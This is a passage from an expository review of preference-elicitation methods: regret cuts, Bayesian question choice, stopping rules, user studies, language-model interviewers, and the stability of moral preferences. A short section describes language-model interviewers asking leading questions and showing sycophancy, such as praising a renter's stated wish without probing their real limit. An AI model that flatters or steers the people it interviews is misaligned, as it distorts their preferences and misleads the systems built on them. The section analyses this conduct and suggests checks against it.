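A cut is permanent, so one early mistake can rule out the person's true weights. For someone with w = 0.7, A is worth 7.6, C 6.7 and B 4.5. If they click on B by accident when comparing it with A, the software rules out every w above 0.46. The next question compares B with C, and they correctly pick C. The software then recommends C and calculates a maximum regret of zero. In fact, C is worth 0.9 less to them than A, and no later question would lead the software to recommend A.

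Escamocher and colleagues measured this effect in simulations with 1,000 options, three to six criteria and simulated people who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Minimax regret questioning found the best option in 28% to 60% of runs. A Bayesian method, which uses probabilities instead of ruling possibilities out entirely, found it in 97% to 100%. The regret method did worse partly because it stopped sooner, after an average of 5 to 17 questions compared with 12 to 36. It stopped sooner because its calculations overstated the certainty of its conclusions. The simulation was also harsher than real use in one respect, because its simulated people were as likely to err on easy comparisons as on close ones. Real people mostly err on close comparisons, where a mistake does less harm.

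Vayanos and colleagues keep the cuts but move them back a little. If a person prefers x to y in question k, the software requires only that w·(x − y) ≥ −ε<sub>k</sub>, where ε<sub>k</sub> is the error in that answer. The errors over all K questions may add up to no more than an allowance Γ:

Γ = 2σ√K · erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

Here σ measures the random variation in how a person perceives an option's utility, p is the desired probability that the allowance covers the person's total error, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, which comes from the normal distribution. For σ = 0.1 and p = 90%, the allowance is about 0.18 for one question and 0.57 for ten. It grows only with the square root of the number of questions because random errors partly cancel.

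The allowance makes the recommendation safer but weakens the guarantee. In the example, an allowance of 0.5 after the person picks A over B lowers the smallest possible w from 0.46 to 0.42 and raises the maximum regret of recommending A from 0.77 to 1.04. The method also protects only against errors on close comparisons. The accidental click above contradicted a utility difference of 3.1, so an allowance of 0.5 would still have ruled out the true weights. Vayanos and colleagues regard this restriction as an advantage, since methods that allow any few answers to be wrong have to be more cautious overall.

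Escamocher and colleagues have a simpler remedy that does cover accidental clicks. Their program draws 4,000 random sets of weights and counts how many of the person's answers each set contradicts. It keeps the sets that contradict at most two more answers than the best set does. It then asks about options on which the remaining sets disagree, and stops when they all favour the same option. In the simulations described above, this did as well as the Bayesian method. One version took about 0.04 seconds per question, while the Bayesian method took 2.6 to 5.5 seconds, a delay a person would notice. That version's accuracy fell to 88% when a quarter of the answers were wrong.

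### Choosing questions with probabilities

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights a person might have. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. That chance is usually calculated with the Bradley-Terry model. A wrong answer makes the true weights less probable but never rules them out, so later answers can raise their probability again.

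One way to choose questions is by expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer will reduce uncertainty about the weights. An equivalent formula is easier to interpret:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is large when the software can't predict the answer, and the second is large when even a person whose weights were known would answer almost at random.

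Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely. If one implies a 90% chance that the person picks the first option and the other implies a 10% chance, the information gain from asking is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both imply a 50% chance, the gain is zero. The answer is equally uncertain in both cases, but only the first question would help distinguish the two sets of weights.

The other common measure is the expected value of information, which Chajewska and colleagues used for prenatal testing. It is the increase in the expected utility of the best recommendation after an answer, compared with the best recommendation now, averaged over the possible answers. If every w in the example is equally likely and people make no mistakes, the best recommendation before any question is C, with an expected utility of 6.5. Asking "A or B?" raises this to 7.38, a gain of 0.88. The gain is 0.81 for "A or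 C?" and 0.78 for "B or C?".

Information gain would also choose "A or B?" here, but the two measures can disagree. Suppose the person has picked A over C, so w is above 4/7 and A is best whatever its exact value. No further question can change the recommendation, so any further question has a value of zero. Now add two options that no one would ever choose over C: D, with scores of (4, 1), and E, with scores of (3, 5). D and E are equally good at w = 0.8, so asking "D or E?" would split the remaining range almost in half and gain nearly a full bit of information, but it would not improve the recommendation.

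Value of information makes sense for a single choice from a known list. Information gain is more suitable when the model will serve later decisions whose options don't exist yet. It also avoids the problem of stopping too early that Boutilier identified.

All Bayesian methods depend on the prior. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied robots that first learn from demonstrations, such as someone guiding a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee. People who concentrate on keeping the cup upright may give little thought to how close it passes to a laptop. A prior based on their demonstration can then assign high probability to the wrong preference about the laptop, and the robot wastes its first questions correcting this. The researchers made the prior flat for attributes that the person had neglected and concentrated it near zero for irrelevant ones. In simulations,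 this improved the robot's performance by 13% after five questions and by 11% after ten. A website that guesses a renter's weights from the listings they open should similarly use a flatter prior for any attribute that hardly varied between those listings.

### Options without a list

Some choices have no fixed list of options. Someone adjusting a photograph can set its brightness and contrast to any value, and will probably like a middle value best, so a weight that always favours more brightness would be wrong. Preferential Bayesian optimization handles such cases by replacing the weights with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, which assumes that similar settings have similar utility. Each comparison updates the probabilities of these functions.

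The program then chooses the next pair by balancing settings that already look good against settings it has little information about. One method draws two functions at random from the distribution and shows the person the best setting according to each. These settings will differ a lot at first and become more alike as the answers accumulate. Ou and colleagues' photograph task was a problem of this kind. The approach finds one good setting quickly but provides little information about the settings it avoids, so it is a poor choice for anyone who needs weights to explain or reuse.

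People can also do more than choose between two options. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, designed a program for planning brachytherapy, a treatment that places a radiation source inside the body. A clinician sets a target and a strict limit for each objective, such as a bladder dose that should be below 513 centigrays and must be below 601. The program shows a few plans, the clinician moves one target or limit, and the program treats this as a ranking of the plans by how close they come to the new value. The researchers tested the approach on people choosing AI-generated images for magazine covers. They report that it helped participants choose faster and trust the result more.

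### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to ask everyone the same number of questions, but this wastes time on people with clear preferences and may not be enough for others. Most alternatives set a tolerance and stop when the maximum regret or the expected loss falls below it. The tolerance should be a loss the person would consider trivial, such as €10 a month in rent, because proving which of two nearly equal flats is better can take many questions and hardly matters.

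Users may want to decide for themselves when to stop. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes a test with 30 people, mostly university students, who could skip questions or ask for recommendations at any time. Five of them asked for recommendations without answering a single question, and the program still provided them. Any system that lets users stop when they like needs a sensible default recommendation for this case.

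*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) combines a rule for choosing questions with a rule for stopping. Its method, ALEC, needs no attributes. The person makes ratio judgements like those in the lung exercise, but between whole options, such as "A is three times as good as B". For n options, ALEC starts with n comparisons that link all the options directly or indirectly, and estimates a score for each option. It then repeatedly pairs the current top-ranked option with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it, and updates the ranking after every answer.

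Direct comparisons are valuable because errors build up along a chain of comparisons. If two options are linked only by a chain of three comparisons, the estimated gap between them has three times the variance of a single judgement. Adding one direct comparison reduces that to three quarters of a single judgement's variance.

To decide when to stop, ALEC calculates an upper limit on the probability that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best option:

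β = sum over rivals j of F(−(d<sub>j</sub> + δ) / (s√R<sub>j</sub>))

Here d<sub>j</sub> is the leader's estimated lead over rival j on a logarithmic scale, and δ = −log(1 − 0.05), or about 0.05, is the tolerance. The typical size of one error is s, and R<sub>j</sub> reflects how directly the comparisons link the leader to the rival and equals 3 for the chain above. F, the cumulative Student's t-distribution, turns the result into a probability. Each term is the probability that one rival beats the leader by more than the tolerance. ALEC stops when the sum falls to 10%, or after 2n extra comparisons. Adding the probabilities counts some cases twice, so the rule tends to require too many questions rather than too few.

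Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested ALEC only in simulations. They simulated the stopping rule with 11 or 15 options and three levels of error. The rule reduced the number of extra questions by 11% to 36%, compared with always asking the maximum of 2n. In the runs it stopped, the loss exceeded the tolerance at most 9.5% of the time, just within the intended 10%. That figure comes from the noisiest case with 15 options, and its margin of error runs from 6.6% to 13.5%. When the researchers assumed that people were more consistent, the rate in the noisiest cases rose to between 17% and 18%. The rule ended only 28% to 70% of the runs. The others reached the maximum without meeting the 10% criterion, so the software should tell users why it stopped.

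Most of the reduction in effort comes from not asking about every pair. With 15 options, ALEC found the best one after 45 comparisons in 85.9%, 75.2% and 65.2% of runs at three increasing levels of answer error. Asking about all 105 pairs found it in 85.5%, 76.1% and 67.5% of runs. The other 60 questions made a clear difference only when the answers were very noisy.

### Tests with people

Simulated people have a true utility function, answer according to the assumed choice model and don't get bored. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested Vayanos and colleagues' method on real people. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 and chose between policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. The researchers used British data to simulate 25 policies, which make 300 possible pairs.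 They described each policy by its results, including life years saved and, for each of six age groups, the chances of survival and of getting a bed.

Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random. Half started with the robust questions and half with the random ones, and everyone solved three short puzzles in between to clear their memory. The researchers calculated the robust questions in advance for every possible series of answers, nearly 30,000 in all, because delays might have revealed which method was in use. The software then made one recommendation from each set of ten answers, and the participant chose between the two.

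This design compares the two methods within each person, and the last choice doesn't depend on any model of their utility. Of the 193 people whose data the researchers kept, 38 had no preference between the recommendations, in some cases because both methods had recommended the same policy. Among the other 155, 94 preferred the recommendation from the robust questions and 61 preferred the one from the random questions. The reported 21% advantage is the difference between these groups, 33 people, divided by 155.

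The result is good evidence that choosing questions carefully can help, but the advantage is modest. Of the participants who preferred one recommendation over the other, two in five chose the one based on random questions. The test can't show whether either recommendation was close to the participant's favourite among the 25 policies. The participants were online workers rather than the people who set hospital policy, though about half said they worked in healthcare.

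Merker and colleagues' experiment is more recent but much smaller. Twelve people each answered ten questions per task under four conditions, with or without the improved prior and with or without a note saying which attribute the robot was unsure about. Each change helped the robot learn, and the two together helped more. The notes also made the questions easier to answer. However, the researchers told participants what the robot should do, so the experiment measured how well the robot recovered an assigned goal, not the participants' own preferences. The questions adapted to earlier answers in all four conditions, so the experiment did not test whether adaptive questions work better than random ones.

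The notes also left one participant unsure how much priority to give the named attribute over the others. In their simulations, Merker and colleagues assumed that people who saw a note considered only the attributes it named. Performance sometimes peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance those attributes against the rest.

### How adaptive questioning goes wrong

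Good questions are often hard to answer, because a question that splits the remaining weights evenly tends to compare two options the person likes about equally. People answer these comparisons least reliably. The questions also get harder as the software learns more, while the person is getting tired. An occasional easy question takes little time and shows whether the person is still paying attention.

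In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who departed from the usual assumptions in several ways, and compared adaptive questions with random ones. When errors were more common on close comparisons, a Bayesian adaptive method still learned faster than random questioning. When people's weights varied from one answer to the next, the adaptive method kept its advantage only if the variation was small.

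Adaptive methods had more trouble with simulated people who changed their minds after the first few questions, as someone might after discovering what a moral dilemma involves. The Bayesian method recovered when there were few attributes. When there were many and the change was drastic, adaptive questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse, because the software was still choosing them based on outdated answers. Adaptive questions also lost their advantage when the model had the wrong form, such as when the software fitted weights to someone who followed a short series of yes-or-no rules. Asking a few practice questions and discarding the answers would let people settle on a view before the adaptive part begins.

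Answers to adaptive questions are also a poor test of the finished model. Someone with w = 0.5 in the three-option example values A at 6 and B at 5.5, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them a 62% chance of picking A. Even a perfect model would correctly predict only 62% of their answers to that question, though it might do far better on ordinary pairs. Keswani and colleagues, citing earlier work, also point out that adaptive data are tied to the model used to choose the questions and may not suit another. Choosing questions adaptively doesn't, in principle, bias the fitting. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek explain that Bayesian updating remains valid when each question depends only on earlier questions and answers. But that holds only if the model's assumptions are right, which the test should check. Researchers should therefore mix some randomly chosen pairs into the interview and keep those answers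 out of the fitting.

People are also harder to compare when they have each answered different questions. In the COVID-19 study, 128 of the 193 participants gave a unique series of answers to the robust questions. If the aim is to compare groups, or if people answer on paper, it is better to choose one good set of questions in advance.

The same applies to reward models, since thousands of annotators can't wait for one another's answers. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, use only the options' attributes to calculate how often to ask each question to keep the largest prediction error small. If only one question in a thousand involves a particular attribute, their method asks it often, whereas random sampling would almost never ask it. With d attributes, d(d + 1)/2 different questions are enough, so a linear model with ten attributes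 needs at most 55, however many are available.

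## Having a language model conduct the interview

Most of the methods in the previous section require a list of attributes up front, so they miss anything not on it, such as a renter's dislike of ground-floor flats. A language model can ask what was wrong with the renter's last flat, follow up on the answer, and bring up things nobody had listed, such as noise or damp. It can also predict from the transcript whether the renter would like a particular flat, without anyone first converting the answers into attribute weights.

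### Interviews by GPT-4

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this approach, which they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when (if ever) it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. The email topic stood in for software design, where people have to decide in advance how to handle many unusual cases.

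In each interview, GPT-4 asked one of three kinds of question. In some, it made up examples, such as an article about yoga and mental health, and asked whether the person would read it. In others, it asked yes-or-no questions about general tastes, and in the rest it asked open questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why. Participants could always answer in their own words. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. For the article topic, two more groups labelled real articles, which the software picked either at random or in turn from 15 clusters of similar articles. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method.

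Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read each person's transcript, paragraph or labels and estimated the probability that the person would answer yes to each case. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, so an estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers measured minute by minute how far this score rose above its level with no information, which favored methods that raised the score quickly.

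This scoring method rewards overconfidence. If a person has a 70% chance of saying yes, an accurate estimate of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while an estimate of 100% scores 0.70. The method is a reasonable way to compare interview methods, but a high score doesn't mean that a decision support system can rely on the probabilities.

The interviews improved predictions on all three topics, but for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only for interviews with invented examples. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on every topic, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. On articles, the interviews also led to better predictions than labelling, and open questions did especially well. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and said the questions raised considerations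 they had not thought of.

For email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. This may have been chance, but some people had also stated rules they did not follow. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer can catch such a mistake by asking about a few examples, before it affects the preference model.

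### Dividing the work with other software

GATE used GPT-4 to choose the questions, keep track of the answers and make the predictions. Later systems often use the language model for conversation and other software for reasoning. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes MeetMate, which schedules meetings. A language model translates each request into a formal constraint, and an optimization program searches the calendar for the best time that satisfies the constraints. The user can then object to the suggested time, which adds another constraint.

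The researchers collected scheduling preferences in a diary study and then watched people use MeetMate. Participants worked out what they wanted partly by reacting to its suggestions. For example, someone might realize they want a 15-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of back-to-back meetings. MeetMate can write a new constraint for that request, which a fixed list of attributes would not cover.

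*LILO* (2025) applies the same division of labour to preferential Bayesian optimization. A language model turns the user's comments into preference labels, and a Gaussian process learns from the labels and determines what to try next.

### BED-LLM, step by step

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, addressed a weakness of plain prompting: language models can write good individual questions but often fail to adapt them to earlier answers. Their program surrounds the language model with a version of the Bayesian method from the previous section. To learn someone's taste in films, it repeats five steps:

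1. **Sample hypotheses.** The language model writes several different profiles of the user, each a paragraph about the films that such a person likes and dislikes. The program aims for at least five.
2. **Discard contradictions.** For each profile, the language model estimates how likely such a person would have been to give each of the user's earlier answers. If any of these probabilities falls below a threshold of 20%, the program drops the profile. It treats the remaining profiles as equally likely.
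3. **Propose questions.** The language model writes eight multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as the last option.
4. **Score the questions.** The language model predicts how a person with each profile would answer each question. From these predictions the program calculates the expected information gain.
5. **Ask.** The program asks the question with the highest score, records the answer and starts again.

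The fourth step rules out questions such as what the user's favourite ice cream is, because the answer is just as uncertain under every film profile. In the film test, a version of the program that considered only uncertainty did no better than telling the language model to ask a good question.

The effect of the second step is clearest in the researchers' other test, the game of Twenty Questions. When GPT-4o asked the questions and the targets were animals, the full method found the answer in 93% of games, compared with 45% for plain prompting. Without the filter, the success rate fell to 25% because GPT-4o kept making guesses that contradicted earlier answers. Designers should therefore check each prediction against the transcript, even when the model interviews fluently.

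As with the permanent cuts in the previous section, one careless answer can eliminate the right profile, although the 20% threshold leaves some room for error and the language model may later write a similar profile. The filter also depends on the model's assumptions about who gives which answer. If the model rates horror fans as unlikely to enjoy musicals, the filter may discard the profile of someone who loves both.

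For the film test, the researchers took the ratings of 200 real people from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, and had OpenAI's o3 summarize each person's taste in a paragraph. A language model given that paragraph then played the user, answering five questions and rating the films the interviewer recommended. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, and the difference was clearest when the interviewer and the user were different language models.

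The film test is weak evidence that BED-LLM would learn a real person's taste, because no person answered a question and the ratings measured how well the films fitted o3's paragraph, not whether the original MovieLens user had liked them. Simulated users may be adequate for some topics and not others, since Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people fairly well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral questions. BED-LLM is still a well-tested way to keep an interview consistent.

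### Starting a series of comparisons with an interview

An interview can also provide the prior for a method that learns from pairwise comparisons. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) describes such a system for people looking for a home. A language model first asks about the person's needs and extracts firm limits, such as the highest acceptable rent, and the importance of each attribute. The program uses this information to generate five artificial comparisons, then asks the person 25 real ones. A neural network compresses the 12 attributes of each home into six numbers to make learning faster.

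The researchers tried two ways of using the interview. In one, the language model set the weights directly. In the other, it only ranked the attributes by importance, and the program drew the weights at random, with a wider spread for attributes that ranked higher and varied more between listings. A third version skipped the interview and started everyone from the same weights, which the researchers had chosen by hand. They tested all three on listings from Madrid, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite playing four kinds of home-seeker, such as a student on a tight budget. The measure was the share of pairs among 50 homes that the finished preference model put in the right order:

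| Starting point | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Weights set directly by the language model | 48.8% |
| The same hand-chosen weights for everyone | 60.5% |
| Random weights guided by the language model's ranking | 61.3% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The direct weights did no better than chance, even after 25 comparisons. They were specific and probably wrong, and the later answers did not correct them. The paper's headline improvement of 25% is for the ranking over these direct weights. The ranking's advantage over the hand-chosen weights is within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the hand-chosen weights did well because all four characters wanted a low price, and such weights would help less with a more varied group of users.

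It is also unclear how much the ranking contributed. As published, the formula centres every weight on zero, so a high rank for rent makes a large weight more likely, but that weight is as likely to favour high rents as low ones. The two interview-based versions also searched within the person's own limits, while the version with hand-chosen weights used wider ones. The test supports the modest conclusion that a language model's first impression should enter a preference model as an uncertain guess, which later answers can easily override.

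*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared predictions from text with collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from those of people with similar histories. Text did much better when the system had little history for a person, and converting the text into a compact, readable table kept most of its predictive value. But a list of weights can sound like a faithful summary of an interview and still predict badly. Before letting anyone edit or rely on such a summary, designers should test it on choices that the language model has not seen.

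### When a question is worth the interruption

Answering questions takes effort, and a language model can often guess a user's answer from what most people want. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) worked out when the model should ask and when it should guess. In their setup, users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, but each user has some probability of differing from their group on any given feature. The system knows how common each group is, asks about some features and guesses the rest. It gains one point for each feature it gets right and loses one for each question it asks.

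Suppose a system is planning a trip with ten choices, each between a cheap option and an expensive one. Half of travellers prefer cheap options and half prefer expensive ones, but each traveller departs from their group's preference on 10% of choices. The system scores one point for each correct choice and loses one for each question it asks. With no questions, it gets five choices right on average. One question settles that choice and usually reveals the traveller's group, so the system guesses the other nine with 82% accuracy. Its average score, after the one-point deduction, is 7.4. A second question lowers the average to 6.6 because the information it adds is worth less than the point it loses.

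Questions are most useful when one answer predicts many others. If travellers differ from their group on 40% of choices, even the first question isn't worth asking. It raises the share of correct guesses only from 50% to 52%, and it lowers the average score from 5 to 4.7.

Now suppose that 90% of travellers lean towards expensive options and 10% towards cheap ones, with departures on 10% of choices as before. If the system asks nothing, it plans an expensive trip for everyone and scores 8.2 on average. Asking one question would lower the average to 7.4, because even an answer typical of the minority would only make the two groups equally likely, so it would give no reason to change the plan. The policy with the best average is therefore to ask nothing, which gives the majority an average score of 9 and the minority 1. A system can treat people with unusual tastes this badly even when its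 calculations are correct.

Park and colleagues also considered objectives that give more weight to people with low scores. They tested these on the sushi rankings of 5,000 people, counting each person's top two of ten kinds as liked and the other eight as disliked. They subtracted 0.3 points for each question. Asking four questions gave the highest average score, but the best number rose to nine with a strong aversion to inequality and to all ten with an even stronger one. The rankings came from real people, but the penalty for each question was an assumption and was the same for everyone. A designer would have to measure how soon users get annoyed or give up.

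More concern for equality does not always mean asking more questions. In the trip example, asking about all ten choices would give everyone the same score, zero, because the effort would cancel the entire benefit. When questions take this much effort, an extreme aversion to inequality can lead back to asking none. The sushi test gave a different result because its questions took less effort.

A real assistant also has to recognize what kind of information is missing. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests this in language models. In one task, the model sees a table of apartments with their rents, commutes and floor areas. It must decide whether it has enough information to choose one for a household, should ask about a preference or an objective, or has to relax a requirement. Asking about another preference doesn't help if no apartment meets the household's requirements.

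### Letting a language model answer for the person

Some systems require more answers than any person could give. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on packages of items, and ten items make 1,023 possible packages. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) use a language model as the bidder's proxy. The bidder describes what they want in ordinary language, and the proxy works out the packages' values from that description. In simulations, the best version came close to the most efficient allocation with a fifth as many queries as a conventional method. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) proposes similar proxies for allocating university courses, where students care about whole timetables as well as individual classes. It reports better allocations and less mental effort, but expects careful study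 before deployment.

A proxy's mistakes are harder to notice than an interviewer's because its answers go straight into the auction as the person's own. If an interviewer misunderstands someone, its next question may sound odd and prompt a correction. But if a student tells a proxy that they dislike early classes, it might give up a course they need for their degree to avoid a nine o'clock start. Proxies should therefore show people a few of the answers that most influenced the result, particularly those that the original description did not clearly settle.

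### Using a preference in the right situation

A preference stated in an interview may not hold in every situation. A renter who hates ground-floor flats might want one for a grandmother who cannot climb stairs. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can recognize such differences from past conversations. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to emphasize classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and computational methods when working with Dr. Park. The test contains 756 conversation histories with simulated users. For each new request, the model must infer which of the user's preferences applies.

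All ten language models did poorly. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified 65% of the relevant details, but only 49% of the details it inferred were right. GPT-4o identified 52%, and 37% of its inferences were right. All the models improved substantially when given only the relevant conversations, so a large part of the difficulty was finding them in the history.

The researchers also examined 50 poor answers from each of two models. Of DeepSeek-R1's answers, 86% used a preference from the wrong context. Half of Llama 3.1 405B's relied on the wording of the request or on common sense instead of the user's history. In this second kind of error, the model assumes the user wants what a typical person would want, so users with ordinary tastes may never notice it. Summaries of the past conversations helped weak models, raising Mistral 7B's score by 13 points. But they slightly lowered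 the scores of reasoning models, probably because they left out details those models could use.

The models in that test are now old, but newer ones still have a related problem. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, gave eight recent models a user's preference directly, so they did not have to infer it. Each of the 1,227 test items pairs two situations with the same request. The preference should guide the answer in one situation but not in the other. The models first chose between four prepared replies, then wrote their own:

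| Language model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
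| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

In one item, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later. A stricter instruction about when to use preferences helped only somewhat, raising GPT-6 Astra's share of suitable pairs of written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%.

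The low figures for written answers probably overstate the problem. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the answers, and some of its judgments are debatable. For example, a person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might really prefer to wait. The researchers also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one option for eating alone and another for eating with company, although this may be a good way for a decision support system to answer when it is unsure. Even so, the models used the preference in both situations so often that an interviewer should ask when a preference applies and record those conditions.

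### Leading questions and agreement

An interviewer can also influence the preferences it is trying to measure. In one of Li and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-4 asked how social structures create situations where someone might feel compelled to steal bread. The question assumes that they do, and a participant who had been thinking about shopkeepers may start thinking about poverty instead.

Li and colleagues checked for such an influence by comparing participants whom GPT-4 had interviewed with those who had only written a paragraph. The two groups said yes to the test cases at similar rates, which is some evidence that the interviews did not push everyone in the same direction. But the comparison could miss individual changes that largely cancel out, as they would if the questions made some people more tolerant of theft and others less. A better test would randomly assign people to neutral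 or slanted versions of the same question and compare their later choices.

An interviewer can reasonably raise a new consideration. In the kidney interviews described earlier, eight people said that a patient's lifestyle mattered, but only after the interviewer had mentioned it, and they may have been sincere. The software should record whether the user or the interviewer brought up each attribute, and test those the interviewer raised by asking the user to make a concrete choice.

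Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If a renter says they would pay anything for a garden, an agreeable interviewer might praise the idea, ask what kind of garden they want and never find out that their limit is €50 a month. The evidence that this distorts preference interviews is still indirect. Lu and colleagues list tests of sycophancy in assistants that remember their users, but their own test measures whether a model sets aside a preference that is still valid but doesn't fit the situation. An interviewer can guard against both problems by following a strong statement with a question about a specific price, such as whether the renter would pay €100 more a month for the same flat with a garden.

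## Checking whether the answers reflect stable preferences

Even without leading questions, an interviewer can elicit preferences that did not exist before it asked. The methods described so far assume that a person already has a preference and that the answer reports it with some error. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, questions this assumption with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research on decision making best fits the third umpire's view.

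Analysts can test the assumption that a person had a preference before being asked about it. If so, the person should usually give the same answer a week later, and rewording the question without changing its meaning should not change the answer.

### How an answer can mislead

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), used a survey that asked the same American voters the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. We would expect this result if 6 people held firm opinions and the other 14 answered at random, since 7 of those 14 would match by chance.

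One question was whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Over three rounds of interviews, the answers almost perfectly fitted the model in which some people hold firm opinions and the rest answer at random. First-round answers predicted third-round answers as well as second-round answers did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the second round would have been the better predictor. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question. Answers to the other questions fitted less well, probably because a few people had changed their minds. People who had brought up a topic unprompted gave much steadier answers about it, so the wording of the questions was not the main problem.

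A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, and it depends on what the question brings to mind. In experiments by Simon (2008), people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A renter who is leaning towards a distant flat may similarly decide that time on the train is useful. If the software asks about commuting at that moment, it will record a weight that may no longer be accurate by the end of the evening. The preference reversals described earlier are another example of constructed preferences.

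People can also read the same question differently. Converse asked a sample of the political elite whether federal aid to schools should go to segregated ones. Some said no because they opposed federal aid to any school, and 7% of the sample showed signs of answering a different question from the one intended. Their opinions may have been firm, but they were about something else. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way for all the groups that answer it. "Which reply is more helpful?" lacks this property if some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others comforting.

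### Kidney choices over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how stable people's answers to a moral question are in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Online participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers meant three of these six to be easy and three to divide opinion. They shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their attributes to make the repeats harder to recognize. They analysed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second, and excluded any session in which a participant failed an attention check.

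| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the person's usual choice, easy cases | 99% | 99% |
| Answers matching the person's usual choice, contested cases | 90–95% | 86–88% |
| Agreement between models of one person from different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Agreement between models of a perfectly consistent rule | 88% | 89% |
| Agreement between models of different people | 75% | 73% |

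The first two rows show how often people made their "usual choice", meaning whichever patient they picked more often. The score therefore cannot fall below 50%, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would average 59%. Judging by the published averages and spreads, two answers from the same person to a contested case disagreed about one time in five, which is more than the 14% a reader might infer from a score of 86%. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six cases. Even so, the participants were much more consistent than Converse's voters, though they had days rather than years in which to change their minds.

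Close calls explain much of the wavering. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers and found that people wavered more when the model gave the two patients similar utilities. Haste does not seem to explain it. In one contested case, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. The number of differing attributes did not matter much either, since answers to one easy pair were 99% consistent even though the patients differed on all five. Misclicks were rare. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

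The lower rows of the table come from a different test. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. To see how much disagreement the fitting itself would cause, they did the same with answers generated by a fixed rule, which compared patients on waiting time, then on dependents if waiting times were equal, and so on. Models of this rule agreed on only 89% of pairs, because one session's answers are not enough to determine the rule. People's own inconsistency therefore has to explain only about 9 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement between the models fitted to their answers.

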